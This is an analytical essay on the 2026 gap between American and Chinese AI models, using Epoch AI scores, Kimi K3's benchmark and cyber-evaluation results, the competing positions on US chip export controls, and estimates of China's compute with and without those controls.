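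The analyst used a preliminary Epoch score of 155.5. Epoch AI later raised it to 157.3, but K3 stayed between the same two American models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months still holds. The score's 90% confidence interval, 154.7 to 159.7, would allow a gap of three to eight months if the American scores were exact. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged the gap to be at least four months, with a median guess of six.

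K3's abilities are very uneven, which no single figure can show. It came first in a ranking of front-end coding (building web pages), with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. The Decoder reported that it scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90%. Earlier Chinese models were uneven too. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but solved only 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, against GPT-5's 73.5%.

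Government testers also found K3 weak at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

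In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. These results were preliminary, and the testers estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The results are good evidence of a large gap in one field, but they don't measure it in months and provide little evidence about other fields.

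Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the usual benchmarks and so made it somewhat weaker elsewhere. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the mathematics and cyber results fit his suspicion. However, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 also did well on a private test of office work, with tasks that Moonshot could not have seen. K3 scored 1543 points, second only to Fable 5's 1574, though it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Tuning may explain some of K3's unevenness, but it can't explain all of its good scores.

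### Models that nobody outside can use

The forward-looking estimate is of when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to a limited group on 7 April 2026. Its own employees had been using a version since 24 February. scaling01 converted Anthropic's figures into an Epoch score of about 161 and extended the Chinese trend lines to that score. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026, and the trend for China as a whole reaches it in March 2027. These dates are 8.6 to 11 months after the limited release in April, with confidence bands from 6.6 to 14.4 months. When K3 appeared, Chinese developers therefore had about five to eight months left. The estimate assumes that recent rates of progress continue.

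Unreleased models affect the backward-looking gap much less. The first public American model to score above K3 appeared on 5 March. If Anthropic's employees already had a model that good on 24 February, K3's minimum gap rises from 4.4 months to 4.7. The correction could be larger, since other American developers may also have had such models early, and scaling01 suggests that longer safety testing in the United States could add about a month. But Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before releasing it, which reduces the gap.

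### The trend as of December 2026

The gap shrank between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, to roughly four to six months on broad tests. It had been smaller before, and there is little evidence from after that summer. The table below uses scores and dates from Epoch AI's updated index to track the best Chinese model over time. The last column shows how long before each Chinese model the American models scoring just above and just below it came out.

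| Best Chinese model on its release | Score | Points behind the best public US model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 124.6 | 3.0 | 14 or more |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1–4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | 6.6 | 7.5–8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 5.0–6.4 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4–5.3 |

R1 was closer to the frontier in January 2025 than K3 was in July 2026, by either measure. China has been catching up quickly if the comparison starts with DeepSeek-V2, but has lost ground if it starts with R1.

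The gap can also shrink in months while growing in points. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 was at least 14 months behind the frontier but only 3 points below it, because the frontier had barely moved in the year after GPT-4. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. A five-month lag now amounts to about 6 points, whereas at the slower rate it would be 2.5. China's lag in July 2026 was about a third as long as in May 2024, but the gap in points was, if anything, larger.

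Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage gap, the main figure for autumn 2026, fell to 6% in June from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reported that it was down to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Because these figures use the same measure, the decline is more informative than any single value. But it can't show how many months of the gap remain, and saturation alone could account for part of it.

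Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. K3's results in mathematics and cyber are consistent with this assessment.

Chinese releases also show signs of slowing. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date, and people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the launch could slip into 2027. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, but built it on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely.

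Such delays matter because the gap grows every day until a new Chinese model narrows it. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which was seven to eight months behind. K3 cut the gap by almost three months overnight. If Chinese developers released their best models half as often, the gap would grow for twice as long between releases, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as K3 did.

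## How do supporters and critics of the controls read the same gap?

Most people in this debate could accept that the best Chinese models trailed by four to six months in the summer of 2026. They disagree about how large the gap would have been without the controls. Their arguments fall into five positions.

| Position | Proponent | Implied gap without the controls |
|---|---|---|
| The controls failed | Jensen Huang, speaking as Nvidia's chief executive in 2025 | About the same |
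| The controls work | Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS | None, or a Chinese lead |
| The controls limit China's total capacity | Lennart Heim, who wrote RAND's 2025 commentary on the gap | Perhaps slightly smaller, with more Chinese laboratories and much wider use of their models |
| The controls backfired | Angela Zhang, a law professor | Larger |
| The controls matter little | Rakesh Kumar, a professor of computer engineering | About the same |

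### "Export control was a failure"

Huang used these words in May 2025, according to Dyos (2025) in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute, calls the chip rules largely a failure "since day one". On this view, the controls were meant to preserve a large American lead, but Chinese developers came close without free access to the best chips. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts put the lead at three years or more in late 2022.

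Much of the evidence that the controls have failed concerns chipmakers rather than AI models. Dyos's report highlights the fall in Nvidia's market share from 95% to 50%. ITIF writes mostly about Huawei's chips, gives DeepSeek one sentence, and wants to keep the controls on chipmaking tools. It also calls the H20 comparable to the H100, although the H20 does arithmetic far more slowly. Lost sales and a stronger Huawei may be good reasons to drop the chip rules, but they don't show how far those rules have held back Chinese models.

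Chinese developers also probably used American chips. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on Nvidia's H800s. According to CSIS, US officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a new chip for China, but Nvidia could make the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) concludes that DeepSeek's success exposed gaps in the early rules and does not show that controls can't work. It argues that if the rules had been corrected sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, whose computational performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. The White House has stated that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with the analyst Chris McGuire.

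Critics can fairly reply that the leaky policy is the one the United States had. But a small gap shows that this policy had no effect only if DeepSeek and Moonshot would have done no better with all the chips they wanted, and the size of the gap is not evidence of that.

Some critics dispute the value of a lead of a few months. A critic could accept that the controls added five months to the gap and still consider those months worthless. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) favoured looser controls because AI far beyond human ability did not seem near and scaling "seems to have hit a wall". Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, appeared less than six weeks later. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a similar split over whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leader a decisive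 advantage.

### "Possible, perhaps even likely"

Allen bases his suggestion that China might have built the first million-chip cluster on his view that it had the talent and investment to compete and mainly lacked chips. Some Chinese executives agree about the shortage, including Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, whom Allen quotes. In May 2025 Wang called limited computing resources the "most severe problem" and expected tighter controls to widen the gap in AI adoption. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that without American restrictions China would have had everything it needed to develop AI "at par or superior to America's".

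This position assumes that, without controls, Chinese companies would have wanted the chips, been able to pay for them and had Beijing's permission to buy them. It also assumes that they would have used the chips to build better frontier models, and not only to provide more services to users. Their ability to pay is harder to accept because, according to Anthropic's own paper, Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to fund the compute they need. The absence of controls would have done little for a company that could not afford the chips, unless having them would have attracted the money.

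Effective controls would produce a persistent gap, but so would a late start or limited funding. Allen is more careful about this than many supporters. In his testimony, he points out that China made rapid gains in solar cells and electric vehicles, where the United States applied no export controls, and he warns against using "cursory anecdotal evidence" to decide what would have happened under another policy. The same caution applies to his million-chip cluster, which he offers as a possibility without estimating how many months it would have taken off the gap.

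### Fewer factories, same flagship

Heim expects the controls to first affect the number of Chinese laboratories and the scale of AI use, which benchmarks do not measure. In his commentary for RAND, he compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products or supply a large market. A Chinese company can match a single training run by concentrating its chips, because even American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. FAI's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* similarly describes the controls as limiting China's total training resources more than individual projects.

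The evidence is mixed on whether a lack of computing capacity limits the use of Chinese models. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks for its service problems in early 2025, but CSIS thinks a lack of capacity probably caused them. AI Frontiers, however, cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, and says that many medium-sized data centres seem too unstable to serve models at scale. DeepSeek can still be short of capacity while chips sit idle in badly run data centres, but the idle chips suggest that poor management also limits the use of Chinese models.

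China also has no obvious shortage of AI labs. In April 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had models that scored within two points of one another on Epoch AI's index. Heim's position is right only if, without the controls, China would have had more such companies, or these three would have run many more experiments and served many more users.

Heim expects a small gap between the best models whether or not the controls are having an effect elsewhere, so a small gap is compatible with his account but is not evidence for it. In spring 2025 he also predicted that China would "likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year", but it did not. In December the best Chinese model was about eight months behind on Epoch AI's index, further behind than R1 had been in January. Something held back China's best models more than he expected, but the gap is not enough to tell whether it was the controls.

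### Did scarcity breed efficiency?

Zhang, whom CSIS quotes, argued that by limiting China's access to chips "the US has inadvertently spurred its innovation". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) explains that engineers who can't add more chips look for ways to use fewer, while American engineers are under less pressure to do so. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, extends the argument and calls the blockade "a catalyst" for open-weight models and Chinese chips.

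Scarcity probably did influence what DeepSeek worked on. The H800 had slow links to other chips, and CSIS notes that many of DeepSeek's methods are ideal for exactly that limitation. But for the controls to have backfired, the extra efficiency must have been worth more than the lost compute. As a rough model, suppose that capability depends on physical compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of a developer's methods, A. Let C<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>1</sub> be their values with the controls, and C<sub>0</sub> and A<sub>0</sub> their values without. Chinese developers came out ahead only if

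A<sub>1</sub>C<sub>1</sub> > A<sub>0</sub>C<sub>0</sub>, or equivalently A<sub>1</sub>/A<sub>0</sub> > C<sub>0</sub>/C<sub>1</sub>.

If the controls halved a developer's compute, its methods would have to be more than twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been on the same date for it to come out ahead. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic progress makes compute go about three times as far each year. At that rate, scarcity would have had to advance DeepSeek's methods by about 8 to 15 months to offset the two- to fourfold penalty that Liang estimated for using the H800. CSIS sees no such jump and considers DeepSeek's gains a continuation of the industry's existing trend. This is only modest evidence that scarcity didn't help, since the industry's trend does not show what DeepSeek would have done with better chips.

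Even a net gain for Chinese developers might not have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies could apply them to far more chips. If a method doubles the efficiency of both sides, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. The gap narrows only if American developers are slow to adopt the method or benefit less from it. They would benefit less from a technique that helps only on chips with slow links, but such a technique only recovers part of the performance lost to those links.

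American developers also face chip shortages. CSIS recounts that OpenAI had to limit use of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 because it lacked GPUs. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, says that finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, which need compute. If so, a chip shortage makes efficiency research more valuable but also slows it.

The best data on the question come from Jin and colleagues, who found that Chinese efficiency research grew relative to American research after the 2022 controls. But they compared the number of author contributions in each country, not the share of each country's AI research devoted to efficiency, so a general boom in Chinese AI research would produce the same result. Their sample also begins in 2022, which leaves too little time before the October controls to tell whether the growth was already under way.

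Their findings on openness give little reason to think the gap at the frontier is narrower. Outside developers often improved on the official versions of open models, but the gains were smaller for larger models. Openness therefore seems to help least with the large flagship models that determine the gap.

To show a net gain, researchers would need to estimate how much compute the controls removed and show that the controls made Chinese methods more efficient by a larger factor. They would have to exclude efficiency gains that cost pressure or DeepSeek's existing habits would have produced anyway. For the gap to have narrowed as a result, American developers must also have benefited less from those gains. Jin and colleagues did not set out to measure any of this, and a small benchmark gap is not a substitute for those measurements.

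Other critics expect the controls to backfire later by creating a stronger Chinese chip industry. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, concedes that the controls have delayed projects and forced Chinese companies to use worse technology, but argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success". The controls could backfire later and still have widened the gap so far. Allen accepts that the controls made China more eager to replace foreign suppliers, but not that they made it succeed faster. He cites an analysis by Bernstein Research, an equity research firm, of China's progress towards self-sufficiency in different parts of the chip industry. He reads this analysis as showing that market conditions and technical difficulty predicted progress better than the extent of the controls did.

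### Chips as one cost among several

Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, argues that the controls "have barely slowed China down" because advanced chips only make AI cheaper. China can instead save money through efficient software, cheaper engineering and better ways of connecting ordinary chips. It is also expanding its electricity supply quickly, so it can run chips that use more power.

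Kumar has to assume that developers still get about as much compute when each unit costs more. That may hold for military projects, where he expects Beijing to absorb the cost. It is less plausible for a start-up with a fixed budget, which can buy less compute when the price rises. The controls can also matter even if money is important, because shortages of money and chips can compound each other.

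Chatham House gives a different reason to doubt that chips determine the pace of AI progress. It argues that more and more progress comes from better algorithms and model design. But a better algorithm usually makes every chip more useful, so the developer with more chips still has an advantage. China has built competitive models despite the controls, but that does not show how much sooner it would have built them with more chips.

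### Claims that fit any result

If the gap widens, supporters can say the controls are working, and if it narrows, they can say it would have narrowed faster without them. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, describes them as slowing Beijing and raising its costs, which is compatible with a gap of any size. Critics can say China would have caught up anyway, treating a narrow gap as support for this view and a wide one as a sign only that catching up will take longer. Chatham House claims that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and Castro warns that America's advantages "will not last indefinitely", but neither gives a date.

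Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said that the latest restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term but also give Beijing more reason to develop its own. Supporters could cite any delay in Chinese models as evidence for the controls, and critics could cite any growth in Chinese chipmaking as evidence against them.

This alone is not a fair reason to dismiss either side. Every claim about the effect of the controls depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe, and an explanation offered after a surprise may still be correct. Former officials told CSIS that the government had recognised the problem with the A800 and H800 by December 2022, two years before DeepSeek released V3, which suggests that RAND's account of DeepSeek's success is more than an excuse. Critics have also been right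 in advance. In January 2025, Brookings was sure that other Chinese companies were developing their own efficient methods, well before Moonshot and Z.ai came as close to the frontier as they did in 2026.

Both claims are easier to test when they specify the size of the effect and a date. A supporter might say that without the controls China would have led by two months in July 2026. A critic might say that the gap that month would have been within a month of its actual size. Nobody could check either statement directly, but each depends on how many more chips China would have had and how much they would have helped, both of which researchers can estimate.

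Few current forecasts are that definite. Heim's prediction of parity in 2025 was, and it failed. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in the chip controls and stopped large-scale distillation. If no such lead appears, Anthropic can say that Washington did too little, and even if one does, we won't know from the forecast which of the two measures was responsible.

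*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall behind by "up to nine months", but any smaller gap would also fit that forecast. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027, without saying by how much. Rhodium Group gives both a date and a size, estimating that strict enforcement would raise America's compute advantage from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. Because that forecast is about chips, converting it into a gap in months requires an estimate of how much capability the extra compute would add.

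## How much compute would Chinese developers have had without the controls?

Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100e in the spring of 2026, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Without the controls, they would probably have had more. Estimates of how many chips would have been inside China range from about what China has now to three times as many, depending mainly on how many Chinese companies would have been willing and able to buy.

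### Counting the chips China has

ChinaTalk added up the compute that Chinese users obtained through four channels.

| Channel | Best estimate (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

The low and high ends of the total's range are almost exactly the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends, so the range is probably too wide unless all four estimates err in the same direction. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

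H20s make up almost half of the legal imports. Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million of them before April 2025, equivalent to only 224,000 H100e. In the year before the H20 replaced the H800, 116,000 H800s provided more than half as much compute. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for serving users. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise the total inside China from 1.8 million H100e to about 3.1 million.

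Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the compute in Chinese companies' own chips, but Chinese factories may have made few of those Huawei chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that TSMC made 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei through 2024. The 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would need about 1.9 million dies, since a 910C contains two, so TSMC could have supplied them all. Every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip has found TSMC dies and Korean memory, according to IFP. The count may also overstate these chips' performance. ChinaTalk puts a 910C at 77% of an H100's speed on paper, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performs only 60% as well as an H100.

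Remote access is the largest and least certain channel. ChinaTalk started with known projects, mainly a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, linked to the American cloud company Oracle and to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It then multiplied its estimate to account for projects that nobody has found. Chinese developers seem able to use rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but delay matters much less between engineers and the chips they control than between the chips that train a model together. The White House also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. Rented chips therefore belong in the total, though some of them could equally serve American customers.

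Nick Corvino, a colleague at ChinaTalk, checked the total by estimating how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and he also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts compared results only after both had finished. Their agreement makes a very large error less likely, but both estimates are so uncertain that such a close match is partly luck. The match also fits poorly with media reports, cited by AI Frontiers, that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused. If those reports were right, an estimate based on use should be well below one based on supply.

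A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the estimate of 1.8 million inside China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only 0.8 million.

### Two estimates of smuggling

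Smuggling leaves no sales records, so analysts have to estimate its scale by simulation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range and records how widely the results vary.

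Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways, first from chips diverted out of lawful trade and then from sales to buyers in China. For the first estimate, it started with publicly alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this figure for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption was that about 25% of smuggling is detected, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave about 530,000 H100e. For the second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each sold and added an allowance for sales it could not observe, which gave about 700,000 H100e. The final estimate combines the two, with more weight on the first.

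The two results are reassuringly close, although they draw on some of the same cases. The main weakness is the uncertain detection rate. A rate of 10% would imply eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%, and Epoch AI says there isn't enough evidence to tell which is closer to the truth.

ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 H100e builds on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security that also shaped Epoch AI's method, so it is not an independent check. Epoch AI's figure is higher partly because Epoch AI assumed a larger share of newer, more powerful chips. These estimates can also change quickly. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of a single criminal case.

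The disagreement makes little difference to the total compute inside China. Epoch AI's estimate is higher for smuggled chips but lower for legal and Chinese-made ones, so its numbers also imply a total of about 1.8 million H100e.

### If China had kept its share of Nvidia's sales

The simplest way to estimate how much compute China would have had is to assume it would have kept its old share of Nvidia's sales. The Council on Foreign Relations says Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, and IFP uses 26%.

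Nvidia disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing for investors, that China and other destinations affected by the October 2023 rules had "consistently contributed approximately 20-25% of Data Center revenue" over the previous few quarters. The other destinations included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, so China's share was somewhat lower. Those quarters came mostly after the first controls, when Chinese customers were buying the A800 and H800. But these did arithmetic about as fast as the chips they replaced, so the figure is still a fair guide to Chinese demand when chips nearly as good as the best were on sale.

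Sales fell sharply once Washington closed that route. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had dropped to a "mid-single-digit percentage", from as much as a quarter. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* attributed the decline to US licensing requirements. Sales to China and the other affected destinations were about $3 billion or more in the quarter to October 2023. In the next quarter, sales to China alone were about $0.9 billion, even though Nvidia's total data-centre revenue rose by 27%.

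To turn the old share into a quantity of compute, we need a world total. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading chip designers have supplied about 20 million H100e. A share of 20–25% gives

0.20 × 20 million = 4 million H100e, and 0.25 × 20 million = 5 million H100e.

This is 2.2 to 2.8 times the 1.8 million H100e now inside China.

The calculation overstates China's compute in one respect, because it assumes China would have bought the same share of every designer's chips as of Nvidia's. Google and Amazon generally rent their chips out through the cloud rather than sell them. IFP estimates that Nvidia accounts for about 63% of American AI chip production. If China had bought 20–25% of Nvidia's chips and none from anyone else, it would have 2.5 to 3.2 million H100e.

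It is also too strict, because it leaves out Chinese companies' own chips. If these had still supplied 0.9 million H100e, the total would be 3.4 to 4.1 million, or about twice what China has.

### What Chinese companies spent

To keep a 20–25% share of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Chinese customers would have had to increase their annual spending about tenfold, from $3–4 billion to $31–39 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $15 billion in the financial year to January 2023, and IFP projected about $155 billion for data-centre compute in the year to January 2026.

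Chinese companies' actual budgets suggest a much smaller figure. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations reported that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. If compute were proportional to this spending and, as IFP assumes, a quarter of the chips outside China went to countries other than the United States, China would have about 1.9 million of the world's 20 million H100e, hardly more than it has now. To reach 4 million, Chinese companies would have had to spend a third as much as American ones.

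The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Chinese companies invest so little mainly because they can't get the chips. If that is right, the estimate of 1.9 million is too low. But if the companies would have been short of money even without the controls, 1.9 million is closer to the truth than 4 million.

Past purchases are more direct evidence of what Chinese customers were willing to pay. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e, between the chip's launch in 2024 and the April 2025 restrictions. IFP's revenue figures imply a price of roughly $25,000 for an H100, so the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s. That would bring the total inside China to 2.3 million H100e. If Chinese customers had bought one H100 for every H20, the total would be 3.1 million, but at about twice the cost.

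These purchases might overstate normal demand, because buyers who expect a ban tend to stockpile. IFP notes that this happened with chipmaking tools in 2024, when several American and allied suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. But the H20 was a poor chip for training, and Chinese companies might have spent more on a better one.

Purchases of the H800 suggest a smaller share than Nvidia's revenue does. Customers worldwide had installed about 900,000 H100s and H800s by the end of 2023, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). China's 116,000 H800s were 13% of these. However, Nvidia had to stop selling the H800 to China in October, while it kept selling the H100 elsewhere.

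### Models of chips made in 2026

Most forecasts of what looser rules would do cover new chips, not the whole stock. IFP produced one in October 2025, when the US government was considering allowing sales of the B30A to China. The B30A was a proposed chip with half the performance of the B300, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip.

IFP's main scenarios can be written as one formula. Let P be the compute in the AI chips that American companies produce in 2026, D the compute in China's own new chips, and X the American compute that reaches China. Let k be the fraction of X that other buyers lose as a result: k is 0 if manufacturers can expand output to meet Chinese demand, and 1 if they can't expand at all. If the United States gets three quarters of the American chips that do not go to China, its advantage in new compute is

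0.75 × (P − kX) / (D + X).

IFP puts P at 6.89 million and D at 0.167 million, both measured in B300s.

| What reaches China in 2026 | X (million B300s) | US advantage if output can expand | US advantage if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 0 | 31-fold | 31-fold |
| Smuggling at the 2024 rate | 0.28 | 11.7-fold | 11.2-fold |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 4.0-fold | 3.3-fold |
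| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |

The usual comparison, between 31-fold and 4-fold, exaggerates the effect of the controls because the 31-fold figure assumes perfect enforcement. Sales at China's old share would give it about three times as much new compute as the smuggling scenario, 1.30 million B300s against 0.44 million. Even this difference is probably too large, because the model leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

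IFP later applied the same approach to the H200, which belongs to the older Hopper generation. It estimated that the US would have 21 to 49 times as much 2026-made compute as China without exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales. The ranges are wide partly because nobody knew whether American developers would make full use of Blackwell's fast 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips lack. The second range also depends on how many chips China would buy.

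IFP calculated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money. It therefore assumed that a given Chinese budget would buy only 70% as much compute in H200s as in Blackwell chips, and that government subsidies would provide up to another $15 billion. In the B30A model, China draws roughly level with the United States only when it buys close to half of the American industry's output, a scenario that IFP calls extreme.

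Washington's actual offer was much smaller. Its January 2026 rule capped sales to China at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated this cap at about 890,000 chips and calculated that this many H200s would raise China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline.

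An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the baseline for that percentage must be no more than about 360,000 H100e. That is closer to a single year's new supply than to the 1.8 million H100e already inside China. Compared with that total, 890,000 H200s would be an increase of about half.

The Council on Foreign Relations considered a larger case, in which Nvidia exports three million H200s in 2026. China would then gain more compute in one year than it could produce in any year until 2028 or 2029. None of these models is a forecast of what Chinese companies would receive, since Beijing could refuse the chips.

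### Beijing's limits on imports

In autumn 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and of the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip weakened for the Chinese market. IFP expected such restrictions to end soon or shrink, because China could not meet its own demand for chips. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get something better.

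Washington then offered the H200, a better chip, but Beijing blocked that too. In December 2025, IFP had noted that China had imposed no restrictions on the H200, and it expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but its refusal suggests that it was willing to give up a good deal of compute to protect Chinese chipmakers.

Beijing's bans came too late to have much effect on the compute China had accumulated by the end of 2025, but they could matter much more for 2026. If Chinese customers had bought 26% of Nvidia's output that year, they would have gained nearly 3 million H100e, more compute than all the chips now in the country provide. The controls are responsible for that loss only if Beijing would have allowed the purchases if there had been no export controls.

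### Huawei, chipmaking tools and world supply

Huawei would probably have sold fewer chips if Nvidia had been free to compete. IFP argues that American sales would add to China's compute without replacing domestic production, because Chinese factories can't meet demand and Beijing steers some customers towards domestic chips. This is plausible for new sales in 2026, when Huawei already has a large business, but less so if there had been no controls since 2022, because Huawei would have faced Nvidia's best chips from the start. In the extreme case, China would have had none of its own companies' chips, which total 0.9 million H100e.

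Huawei could have made more AI chips without the controls on chipmaking tools and memory. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had restricted in December 2024. Each 910C uses two dies, so with enough memory Huawei could have made about 750,000 chips. On ChinaTalk's conversion, the difference is roughly 350,000 to 420,000 H100e in one year. Better tools could have added more. IFP cites two reports suggesting that only 5–20% of the AI chips Huawei produces work, compared with a likely 60–80% of Nvidia's Blackwells.

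In a baseline without any controls, Huawei would therefore have more capacity but face stronger competition. If the baseline removes only the chip controls, Huawei would face that competition without the extra capacity, so there would be less room for Chinese-made chips.

Giving China 20–25% of the existing 20 million H100e assumes that every extra chip for China would have meant one fewer for another buyer. If manufacturers could have made more chips, and other buyers had kept the 18 million or so H100e they have now, China's 20–25% share would be 4.5 to 6 million H100e. But the fixed-supply assumption is probably more accurate for much of the period, since Nvidia had more willing buyers than chips.

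Supplying China could even have reduced the world's total compute. IFP points out that H200s and Blackwells need much of the same memory and packaging capacity, and that a silicon wafer yields less compute when made into Hopper chips like the H200 than when made into Blackwells. If supply were fixed, much of China's gain would have come at the expense of the United States, so the ratio between the two countries would have changed by more than China's total alone suggests.

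### How far the estimates differ

The table compares the main estimates with what Chinese developers have now. The third column compares each estimate with only the chips inside China, and the fourth with all the compute they can use today, including the roughly one million H100e they rent abroad.

| Assumption about a world without the controls | Chips in China (million H100e) | Compared with 1.8 million inside China | Compared with 2.8 million including rentals |
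|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese spending stays at a seventh of American spending | 1.9 | 1.1 times | 0.7 times |
| The money spent on H20s buys H100s | 2.3 | 1.3 times | 0.8 times |
| Each H20 is replaced by an H100 | 3.1 | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
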